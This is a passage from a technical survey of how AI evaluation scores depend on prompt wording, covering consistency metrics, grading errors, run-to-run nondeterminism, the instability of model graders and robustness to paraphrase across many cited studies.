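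Scores for repeated runs of an identical prompt, including pass^k, the version used for agents, also depend on the number of runs. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave eight models 100 short commonsense puzzles and reported both accuracy and the share of puzzles solved in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had 80.3% accuracy and solved 74.0% of the puzzles in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 74.3% accuracy and solved about 58% in every run. The paper describes ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The accuracies all end in .0, .3 or .7, as they would with three runs of 100 questions. Solving 74% of the puzzles in all of three runs is a much weaker result than solving 74% in all of ten.

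### Disagreement between pairs

Pairwise disagreement largely avoids this problem. Five wordings make ten pairs. If the model gets a question right in four of the five wordings, four of the ten pairs have different marks. If it gets the question right in two, six pairs do. In the example, three of the ten questions have disagreement rates of 40%, 40% and 60%, and the other seven have rates of zero, so the average is 14%.

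That 14% is also the gap between any-wording and all-wordings accuracy when there are only two wordings (87% minus 73%). Adding wordings makes the estimate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it, because it always compares two wordings at a time. It is therefore the better measure for comparing studies that used different numbers of paraphrases.

One common variant does depend on the number of wordings. Faghih and colleagues calculate the chance that two independently drawn wordings receive different labels as 1 − Σq², where q is the share of wordings with each label. Independent draws can pick the same wording twice, which always counts as agreement, so the result for the example is 11.2% instead of 14%. Multiplying by k/(k − 1), here 5/4, removes the difference.

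*RoParQ* (2025) calculates its consistency score, XParaCon, from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three paraphrases of each question. If each paraphrase gets a single right-or-wrong mark, the standard deviation is zero when the marks agree and about 0.47 when they don't. The average then shows how many questions had mixed marks, but not whether the model was right once or twice in three tries. Pairwise disagreement likewise counts one right answer in five the same as four in five. Both measures treat question 10, which the model always gets wrong, as perfectly consistent.

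Comparing answers instead of marks also detects when the model gives different wrong answers to the same question. If every wrong answer is different, all ten pairs for question 10 disagree, as do nine of the ten pairs for question 9, and pairwise disagreement rises from 14% to 27%. The gap between the two measures depends on how often the model is wrong. It was large for Llama-3 8B on MATH-500, but for GPT-4.1, which got about nine in ten answers right, Faghih and colleagues report 3% disagreement between marks and 5% between answers. When a question has only one correct answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

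### Splitting the variance

The brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues compares the effect of wording with the effect of question difficulty. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over the whole grid is a(1 − a), which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the example. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits it into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p) within questions

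The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for questions 7 and 8, 0.24 for question 9 and zero for the rest, so the second part, the average within questions, is 0.056. The first part, the variation between questions, is the remaining 0.104. The brittleness score is 0.056 / 0.16, or 35%.

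The numerator of this fraction, 0.056, is exactly half of the 11.2% above, so it adds nothing to pairwise disagreement. The denominator makes the score behave differently. Suppose a new version of the model gets question 10 right in every wording and is otherwise unchanged. Mean accuracy rises to 90% and all-wordings accuracy to 70%, while pairwise disagreement stays at 14%. But total variance falls to 0.09, so brittleness rises from 35% to 62%. This happens even though the model has only improved, because with fewer consistently wrong answers, wording accounts for a larger share of the remaining variance.

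This makes high scores hard to interpret. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now know most of the material and differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Saturation can produce this result, but so can guessing. If a benchmark is so hard that a model picks among four options almost at random, it gets no question consistently right or wrong, and nearly all the variance lies within questions. The smaller models in the study probably guess a good deal on GPQA, so we can't tell from the score alone which explanation applies, and it would help to report accuracy as well.

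Three details of the calculation also affect the result:

- The researchers ran each prompt once. Any change that would have occurred on simply running the prompt again counts as an effect of wording, so they describe the wording part as an upper bound. With repeated runs, the variance would split into three parts, for questions, wordings and runs.
- The score tends to rise with the number of wordings, for the same reason that independent draws understate disagreement. With two randomly chosen wordings per question, the example would average about 22% instead of 35%.
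- To get one score per model, they add up the variances from all benchmarks before dividing. Variance is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, so benchmarks on which the model scores about half count more than those it finds easy.

### When answers are free text

All of these scores depend on a program correctly judging whether an answer is right, or whether two answers are the same. For multiple choice, the program compares letters. For numbers, it first converts them to a common format, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal. Sentences are harder to compare because word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, for answers as well as questions.

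A similarity measure scores two texts, and the evaluator treats pairs above some threshold as the same. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a prompt that describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and wheezing and asks for a diagnosis in a set format with two named fields. The table shows scores from two embedding-based measures. BERTScore compares texts word by word, and the Universal Sentence Encoder compares them as wholes.

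| Response | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: correct diagnosis, correct format | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Synonyms: correct diagnosis, wrong field names | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Changed sentence structure: wrong diagnosis, wrong field names | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Renaming the fields lowered the BERTScore by 0.22, and changing the diagnosis lowered it by only another 0.08. Both responses would count as inconsistent with a threshold of 0.8 and as consistent with a threshold of 0.6. The second measure separates them better here, but one case isn't enough to show that it does so in general. The underlying problem is that these measures weigh all of the text, while a patient cares mostly about the name of the disease.

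Alternatively, a model grader can mark each answer against a reference or judge whether two answers say the same thing. Marking against a reference takes one judgment per answer but does not distinguish one wrong answer from another. Comparing every pair of answers shows whether the wrong ones differ, but it takes ten judgments for five wordings and 45 for ten.

A grader's inconsistency can be mistaken for the model's. Faghih and colleagues kept the grading prompt and criteria identical across the paraphrases of a question. They also required three of the four graders to agree, including both of the stronger ones, which probably explains why their results for GPT-4.1 cover only 405 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions they sampled. This rule removes doubtful grades, but if graders disagree most about vague or hedged answers, it may also remove some of the questions on which the model was least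 stable.

### Scores from probabilities

In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues introduced POSIX, a "prompt sensitivity index" that uses the model's probabilities and needs no answer key or grader. They designed it to capture differences between wrong answers, which accuracy ignores, and changes in confidence when the answer stays the same.

The index starts with N wordings of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and the model's responses to them, y₁ to y_N. For each response, it compares the probability of that response after its own prompt with the probability of the same response after each of the other prompts:

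ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ, and dividing by it keeps long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all prompts in the dataset. It is zero if rewording never changes the probability of any response.

In the invented *Homeland* example from earlier, the change in wording lowered Showtime's probability from 41% to 37% and raised HBO's from 38% to 40%, which changed the greedy answer from Showtime to HBO. Treating each name as one token and using natural logarithms, the two terms are |log(0.37/0.41)| = 0.10 and |log(0.38/0.40)| = 0.05, and ψ is about 0.08. If the model instead gave Showtime 90% after the first wording, and Showtime 45% and HBO 40% after the second, the answer would be Showtime both times, but ψ would be 0.69.

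The second model is therefore about nine times as sensitive as the first by POSIX, although only the first model changed its answer. A slightly larger shift would change the second model's answer too, and sampling at a higher temperature would expose this weakness. But a user who reads only the greedy answers would see the first model as the more sensitive one. In free text, two responses can also mean the same thing in different words and still have very different probabilities, which raises the index without any change in meaning.

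Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 variants of each kind for every prompt. For the Llama-2 7B base model on MMLU, the index was 1.12 for template changes and 0.16 for paraphrases. With natural logarithms, these values mean that the probability per token typically changed by factors of about 3 and 1.2, respectively. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had a larger effect than template changes.

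The method also requires more computation and more access to the model than counting right answers does. The number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of wordings, so a prompt with 20 variants, plus the original, requires 441 probabilities, compared with 21 answers to mark. The evaluator must also be able to obtain the probability the model assigns to a text it did not generate in reply to that prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues could do this because all eight models they tested were open.

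## Telling model instability from grading errors and chance

A model's mark can change between two wordings of a question even when the wording has no effect, because the grading program missed a right answer, the model changed its answer by chance, or a model grader marked equivalent answers differently. Flip rates, pairwise disagreement and the brittleness score all count these changes as inconsistency unless evaluators measure grading errors and chance variation separately.

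### Right answers marked wrong

A grading program can make a large effect appear where none exists. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test of whether wrong hints mislead models. The grading program marked 154 of 400 responses correct when the prompt contained no hint, and none of 400 when it contained a wrong hint. When the researchers read the responses, they found that every one marked wrong gave the right answer followed by a source marker in square brackets. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the program treated it as part of the answer. After the researchers deleted the markers, the same program marked all 800 responses correct, so the hint had changed only how often the marker appeared.

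Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading errors account for much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with greedy decoding and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for a response, but not the questions. They compared conventional scoring with a model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the response.

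The researchers scored the four open models on multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood, which was the conventional method. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as the answer, without having the model write a reply. This can go wrong when the template doesn't match the way the model would normally reply. A model that was about to write "The correct answer is B" may give all four letters a tiny probability as the next token, and the differences between those probabilities may have little to do with the answer it would have written.

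On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the model grader. The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the model grader. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order and a value around 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

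A carefully written program can do as well as a model grader. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional grading program simplified each mathematical expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. Its rank correlation was 0.96, the same as the model grader's. Better grading helped less on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, where it raised the correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template.

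Newer work suggests evaluators should report format failures alongside accuracy. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports how widely two measures varied across prompt formats for each model, accuracy and the share of responses from which a program could extract an answer. The spreads were 55 and 74 points for Gemma-2 9B, and 76 and 97 for Phi-4. Because a response counts as wrong when the program can't extract an answer, extraction failures probably explain much of the spread in accuracy. Stronger models have the problem too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, lightly cleaning the output before marking raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

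### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed. Their human labels support this for average scores but not for individual answers. For each benchmark, they had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The marks were identical across the templates for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Nearly half the GPQA Diamond questions therefore got a different mark under at least one template, although they read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

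Both findings can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel. The ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172 questions. If Gemma-2's marks vary on 14% of them, as in the human sample, that is about 164 questions. If the model's result on each of those were a separate coin toss under every template, the number of right answers would have a standard deviation of √(164 × 0.25), or about 6.4 questions, which is roughly half a percentage point. Hua and colleagues measured a deviation of 0.005, which is about what we should expect if one answer in seven were changing at random.

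The steadier average is useful for comparing two models' average scores, but it is little reassurance to a user who asks one question. The result also concerns templates, so it doesn't show what happens when the question itself is reworded. Because the researchers ran each prompt once, some of the changes in the human-marked answers may have been due to chance.

### When the format is part of the task

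A formatting failure can reasonably count as a model error rather than a grading error when a program has to read the model's output, because the program can't use a right answer in the wrong format.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), measured the two kinds of failure separately. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. They wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times to see how much the outputs varied without rewording. Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained readable JSON 98.6% of the time with the original instructions, but 30.9% of the time with one paraphrase. For Llama-3 8B, the share fell from 94.7% to 14.8%. These two models still usually chose the same category, with agreement between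 wordings often above 90%.

A person reading the replies would have noticed little difference, but a program that needed JSON would have failed on most of them. Even with the original instructions, only about 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained nothing but JSON, so a stricter program that could not skip the surrounding text would have rejected the rest. Mistral-7B's share of readable JSON stayed between 96% and 98% under all four wordings, so these collapses are not inevitable in models of this size. For software, a useful report therefore gives both the share of answers with the right content and the share that the software can use.

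### Changes that happen by chance

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. The probability that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. An evaluator who ran two wordings once each would therefore see different marks on about 42% of such questions, even though the wording had no effect.

The remedy is a repeated-run baseline, which is how often answers change when the same input is run again. The table compares two invented models that both have an average accuracy of 70%.

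| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer in wording 1 | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of a right answer in wording 2 | 70% | 50% |
| Marks differ between two runs of the same wording (average) | 42% | 34% |
| Marks differ between a run of wording 1 and a run of wording 2 | 42% | 50% |
| Extra disagreement due to wording | 0 points | 16 points |

The models' disagreement rates are similar, at 42% and 50%, but comparing each with its baseline shows that only Model B is sensitive to the wording. The extra disagreement equals the square of the difference between the two chances, which for Model B is 0.4² = 0.16. Small effects are hard to detect because of the squaring, with a 10-point difference in accuracy between two wordings adding only one point of disagreement.

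Researchers who measured this baseline for question answering still found an effect of wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models about 400 questions from three benchmarks, each in seven equivalent wordings, and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. Answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. The same was true under greedy decoding, where repeated runs of one wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

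Those few percent matter when the measured instability is small. Rerunning the same prompts could plausibly produce much of the 1.35% mismatch that Faghih and colleagues found for GPT-4.1-mini after strict filtering, but not the 13% they found for Llama-3 8B.

Tests of refusals need repeated runs for the same reason. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds a stricter baseline for edits to a user's stated identity by comparing them with ordinary paraphrases.

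### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Even under greedy decoding, rounding can change the probabilities slightly from run to run. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a program computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the changing order of addition to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The routines that do the arithmetic are fast partly because they divide the work differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control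 other people's requests and so sees results vary unpredictably.

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this setup took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

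Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices at 32,640 points in a text when it processed the text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 points (0.19%). Rerunning the text alone changed nothing. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of points where the two leading tokens had probabilities within about 5% of each other (40% and 39%, for example).

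Such rare changes can still affect many full-length replies. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on GSM8K, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy. They also found that the effect can vanish at particular text lengths. Batching made no difference with 512-token passages, but with 384-token passages it changed the gap between the leading tokens about half the time at some batch sizes. An evaluator who checked only the 512-token passages would have concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable.

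Long chains of reasoning give these small differences more chances to change the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one case, the most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.8% and "have" at 43.9% on one setup, but "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64% on another. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups, or nearly three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than the usual 16-bit formats, the deviation on AIME fell to zero. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using 32-bit arithmetic or reporting several sampled runs with error bars.

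### How greedy decoding magnifies near-ties

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the chance variation but can make the effect of wording look larger. Suppose a model gives answer A 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, and otherwise gives answer B. These are its rates at temperature 1, where two runs disagree 49.5% of the time if they use the same wording and 50.5% if they use different wordings, so wording adds one percentage point. Under greedy decoding, as in the *Homeland* example, runs of the same wording always agree and runs of different wordings always disagree.

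Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this effect in models that compare two responses and pick the better one. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 comparisons under 48 wordings of the instructions, showing the two responses in both orders. As they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls would disagree fell from 35.4% to 0.6%, but the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 points. For Gemma 4 31B, the increase was 1.4 points.

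A test at temperature zero therefore measures whether the model's preferred answer changes with the wording, while a test at a higher temperature measures how far the wording shifts the probabilities of its answers. The two results are not interchangeable. If a product samples its answers at temperature 1, evaluators who test the same model at temperature zero may blame the wording for variation that users will mostly experience as chance.

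### Graders that react to their own instructions

Hua and colleagues used the same grading prompt for every template, so their results could not show how sensitive the grader was to that prompt. They also tried a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge, and most figures hardly changed. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was both a tested model and the main grader, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it graded its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

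In 2026 several groups tested graders by rewording their instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 model graders 880 items to judge. Each item came with two versions of the instructions. For example, one asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The graders saw each version twice, which gave a baseline for how often they agreed with themselves when the wording stayed the same. The table shows how much lower agreement was between the two versions than between repeats, averaged over graders whose repeats agreed at least 90% of the time.

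| Grader's task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped the graders by company before testing for significance. Only the losses for coherence and truth were then clearly above two points, which they had set as the smallest loss that mattered. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale, on which a rating can slip from 4 to 3 without a real change in judgment. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. The study is weaker because nobody independent checked whether the paired instructions require the same judgment.

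The study also shows that a noisy grader can look stable if it is judged only by how much rewording lowers its agreement with itself. On coherence, Llama-3 8B agreed with itself on every repeat but on only 66.8% of reworded instructions, a drop of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 67.0% of repeats and 61.6% of reworded instructions, a drop of 5 points. DeepSeek's ratings changed between wordings slightly more often than Llama's did, but they changed nearly as often when the wording stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the effect of wording from a grader whose repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

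Other studies find larger effects under harder conditions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good responses 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on each pair disagreed with the majority. The order of the two responses varied at random between trials, so some of this disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever response came first. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though that test covered only ten questions. Yagubyan calculates that, on average, it took 11 trials for the majority verdict to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

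*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of an unchanged prompt. Across five wordings, it averaged 0.40 for five graders, compared with 0.80 for human annotators who received the same reworded instructions. When graders marked answers against a reference, the task closest to ordinary benchmark grading, agreement ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Rewording the grader's prompt changed the models' rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts in one question-answering test, but in none of them in one dialogue test.

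The stability of a model grader's verdicts depends heavily on the grader and the task. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that replacing a detailed marking scheme with a one-sentence instruction lowered one grader's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. A second combination of grader and tested model did not show the same consistent pattern. A yes-or-no check against a reference answer is probably among the safer uses of a model grader, but evaluators still have to measure how stable it is with their own prompt.

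### A design that separates the sources

An evaluator can separate these effects by repeating each step of the test while holding the others fixed. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each in five wordings, and the model answers each wording twice, giving 2,000 answers. A grader marks every answer twice with grading prompt A and once with prompt B, a rewording of A. The evaluator then compares pairs of marks, as in this table of invented results.

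| Pair of marks | Disagreement | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, prompt A both times | 1% | Chance variation in the grader |
| Same answer, prompt A and prompt B | 4% | Grader's sensitivity to its prompt: 4 − 1 = 3 points |
| Two runs of the same wording, prompt A | 7% | Chance variation in the model: 7 − 1 = 6 points |
| Two different wordings, prompt A | 15% | Effect of the question's wording: 15 − 7 = 8 points |

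Someone who had run and graded each wording once would have seen only the 15%, about half of which remains after subtracting the repeated-run baseline.

Even those 8 points may include grading errors, because one wording may lead the model to write answers in a form that the grader always misreads. Grading the same answers again would only repeat the error. To find it, people need to mark a sample, such as all ten answers to each of 30 questions, without knowing which wording produced which answer. If the effect of wording on those questions is 8 points by the grader's marks and 5 by the human ones, the grader's handling of different answer forms probably accounts for the other 3, though 30 questions give only a rough estimate. If software will read the answers, the evaluator should also record unreadable ones as a separate outcome.

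A baseline from repeats in one setup can be badly wrong for another. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a grader, its repeated coherence ratings agreed 99.8% of the time through a direct connection and 68.4% inside an agent program. Running the wordings and repeats in random order also helps, because otherwise one wording might run mostly when the server is busy.

With few repeats, chance variation can still look like an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues showed this by giving identical prompts different labels, as if they were separate wordings. With two runs per prompt, the usual calculation gave 4.1 points of disagreement due to wording, although the true figure was zero. A corrected calculation, which estimates chance variation from pairs of separate runs and never compares a run with itself, gave −0.5 points. In a comparison of graders, the same correction reversed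 which of two models appeared more sensitive to its prompt. Including some identical prompts under different labels is an easy way to check any analysis of this kind.

Designs like this come from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics used to estimate how far a score would hold under other equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the version for model graders, in which every grader scores every response under every prompt, several times each. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a test's noise can't be calculated from a single run. It also shows that if a grader favors one system over another, adding questions doesn't reduce that bias, and only additional graders can average it out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) identifies temperature and scoring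 method as choices whose effects don't average out within a test, and recommends reporting how the result changes when the evaluator chooses differently.

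## How well accuracy holds when questions are reworded

Early studies reported very large effects from small changes to prompts. Sclar and colleagues found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing (cited in Sadrieh 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). In Cao and colleagues' study of worst prompts, larger models were no steadier, and the standard deviation across wordings rose slightly from the 7B to the 70B Llama-2 model. GSM-Symbolic generated variants of grade-school math problems from templates and found that models were strongly sensitive to surface changes, especially new numbers, although changing the numbers also changes the problem itself. The models tested are now old, and the grading errors that Hua and colleagues describe may have inflated some of the gaps.

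### What typos, padding and paraphrases cost

Romanou and colleagues published one of the broadest recent tests in October 2026. They made four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested eight models on the changed versions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
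|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

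Word-level edits, such as typos and split words, lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points for all eight models. Paraphrases lowered it by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. The models differed most on padding, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than 21 points and GPT-5's by less than one.

These figures are worst cases, because each one is the largest drop from any edit in the group. Taking the largest drop inflates the result even when the edits don't affect accuracy. For example, if five such edits each produce a score that varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score will be about 1.2 points below the true score on average. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not remove this chance variation. The variation is far too small to explain the losses from word-level edits, but it could account for most of the losses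 below two points.

The losses from typos come from heavily damaged text, in which each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell fairly steadily as typos were added, so a single typo should cause a much smaller loss. Extra spaces and line breaks did little harm even in large numbers, but quotation marks did more harm as their number grew. Combining edits did more harm still, with some pairs lowering Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45%. Applying the same two edits in the opposite order could give quite a different result.

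This order doesn't always hold in other tests. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety and robustness tests that covers Gemini 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, models generally did better on word-level edits than on rewrites in another style, especially heavy ones. The two projects use different tasks and amounts of editing, so neither shows whether typos or rewording generally reduces accuracy more.

### Small changes in the average and large changes underneath

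Faghih and colleagues tested only paraphrases, on 13 models. The newest were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Mean accuracy across wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. But for some models, about 23% of questions were marked differently by majority vote across wordings than on the original wording. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

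| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Mean accuracy across wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 38.4% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| Questions whose majority mark differs from the original mark | 14% | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| Questions with more than one mark across wordings | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |

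On SimpleQA, the vote changed GPT-4.1's marks on 14% of questions but its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The number of answers that became correct almost equaled the number that stopped being correct, and changes between a wrong answer and no answer don't affect accuracy.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on logical reasoning problems with and without added irrelevant statements. With the statements added, the model went from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, although the result changed on nearly three in ten problems.

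In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing questions about pathology slides had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four systems covered, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. A hospital that compared the systems only by accuracy would miss that two pathologists who worded a question differently could get different answers about the same slide.

Average accuracy sometimes falls for a whole group of models when questions are reworded. On GSM8K, all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested had lower mean accuracy across wordings than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Faulty paraphrases could explain a good part of this drop. Human checkers disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they saw. If all of those paraphrases changed the correct answer, even a perfect model would lose nearly 7 points. Majority voting removes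 most errors of this kind, and it also removed most of GPT-4.1's loss. The instability on TruthfulQA needs another explanation, since checkers disagreed with the filters on only 2% of those pairs.

Rewriting can lower accuracy more on tasks that depend on exact relations. In the logic test, reordering the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. A full rewrite may reverse how a relation is stated, such as changing "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A", so the model has to make an extra inference as well as process new words.

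### Scores and rankings

A benchmark can overstate every model's accuracy and still rank the models correctly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports roughly this pattern for 34 models, mostly open ones from 2024 and earlier, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. The researchers then built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one wording of each question.

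On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than they typically did on the mixed versions, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. Across the benchmarks, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions on average. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 when every pair reverses, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

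Models may score higher on the original questions because their training data contained them word for word. If so, the gap should be larger for older benchmarks, whose questions have been online longer. The researchers found a weak trend in that direction, but with only six benchmarks it was not statistically significant.

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, on three kinds of task. The tasks included SQuAD, in which models find an answer in a passage, and AMEGA, in which they write free-text answers about clinical cases and a model grader scores each case out of 50.

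| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 of 50 |
| Average loss from new syntax | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 of 50 |
| Kendall's tau, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's tau, new syntax | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar. But flawed synonym substitutions could also explain the MMLU scores. Eleven models, from five companies, scored above 75% in the original wording, and all eleven lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points when synonyms were substituted. If the models differed in how well they understood synonyms, their losses should vary more than that. We would expect nearly equal losses if the substitutions had spoiled about a tenth of the questions, as when "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The losses could also be this similar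 if the models had memorized the original wording. Either explanation would fit the almost unchanged ranking, because both would lower the strong models' scores by similar amounts.

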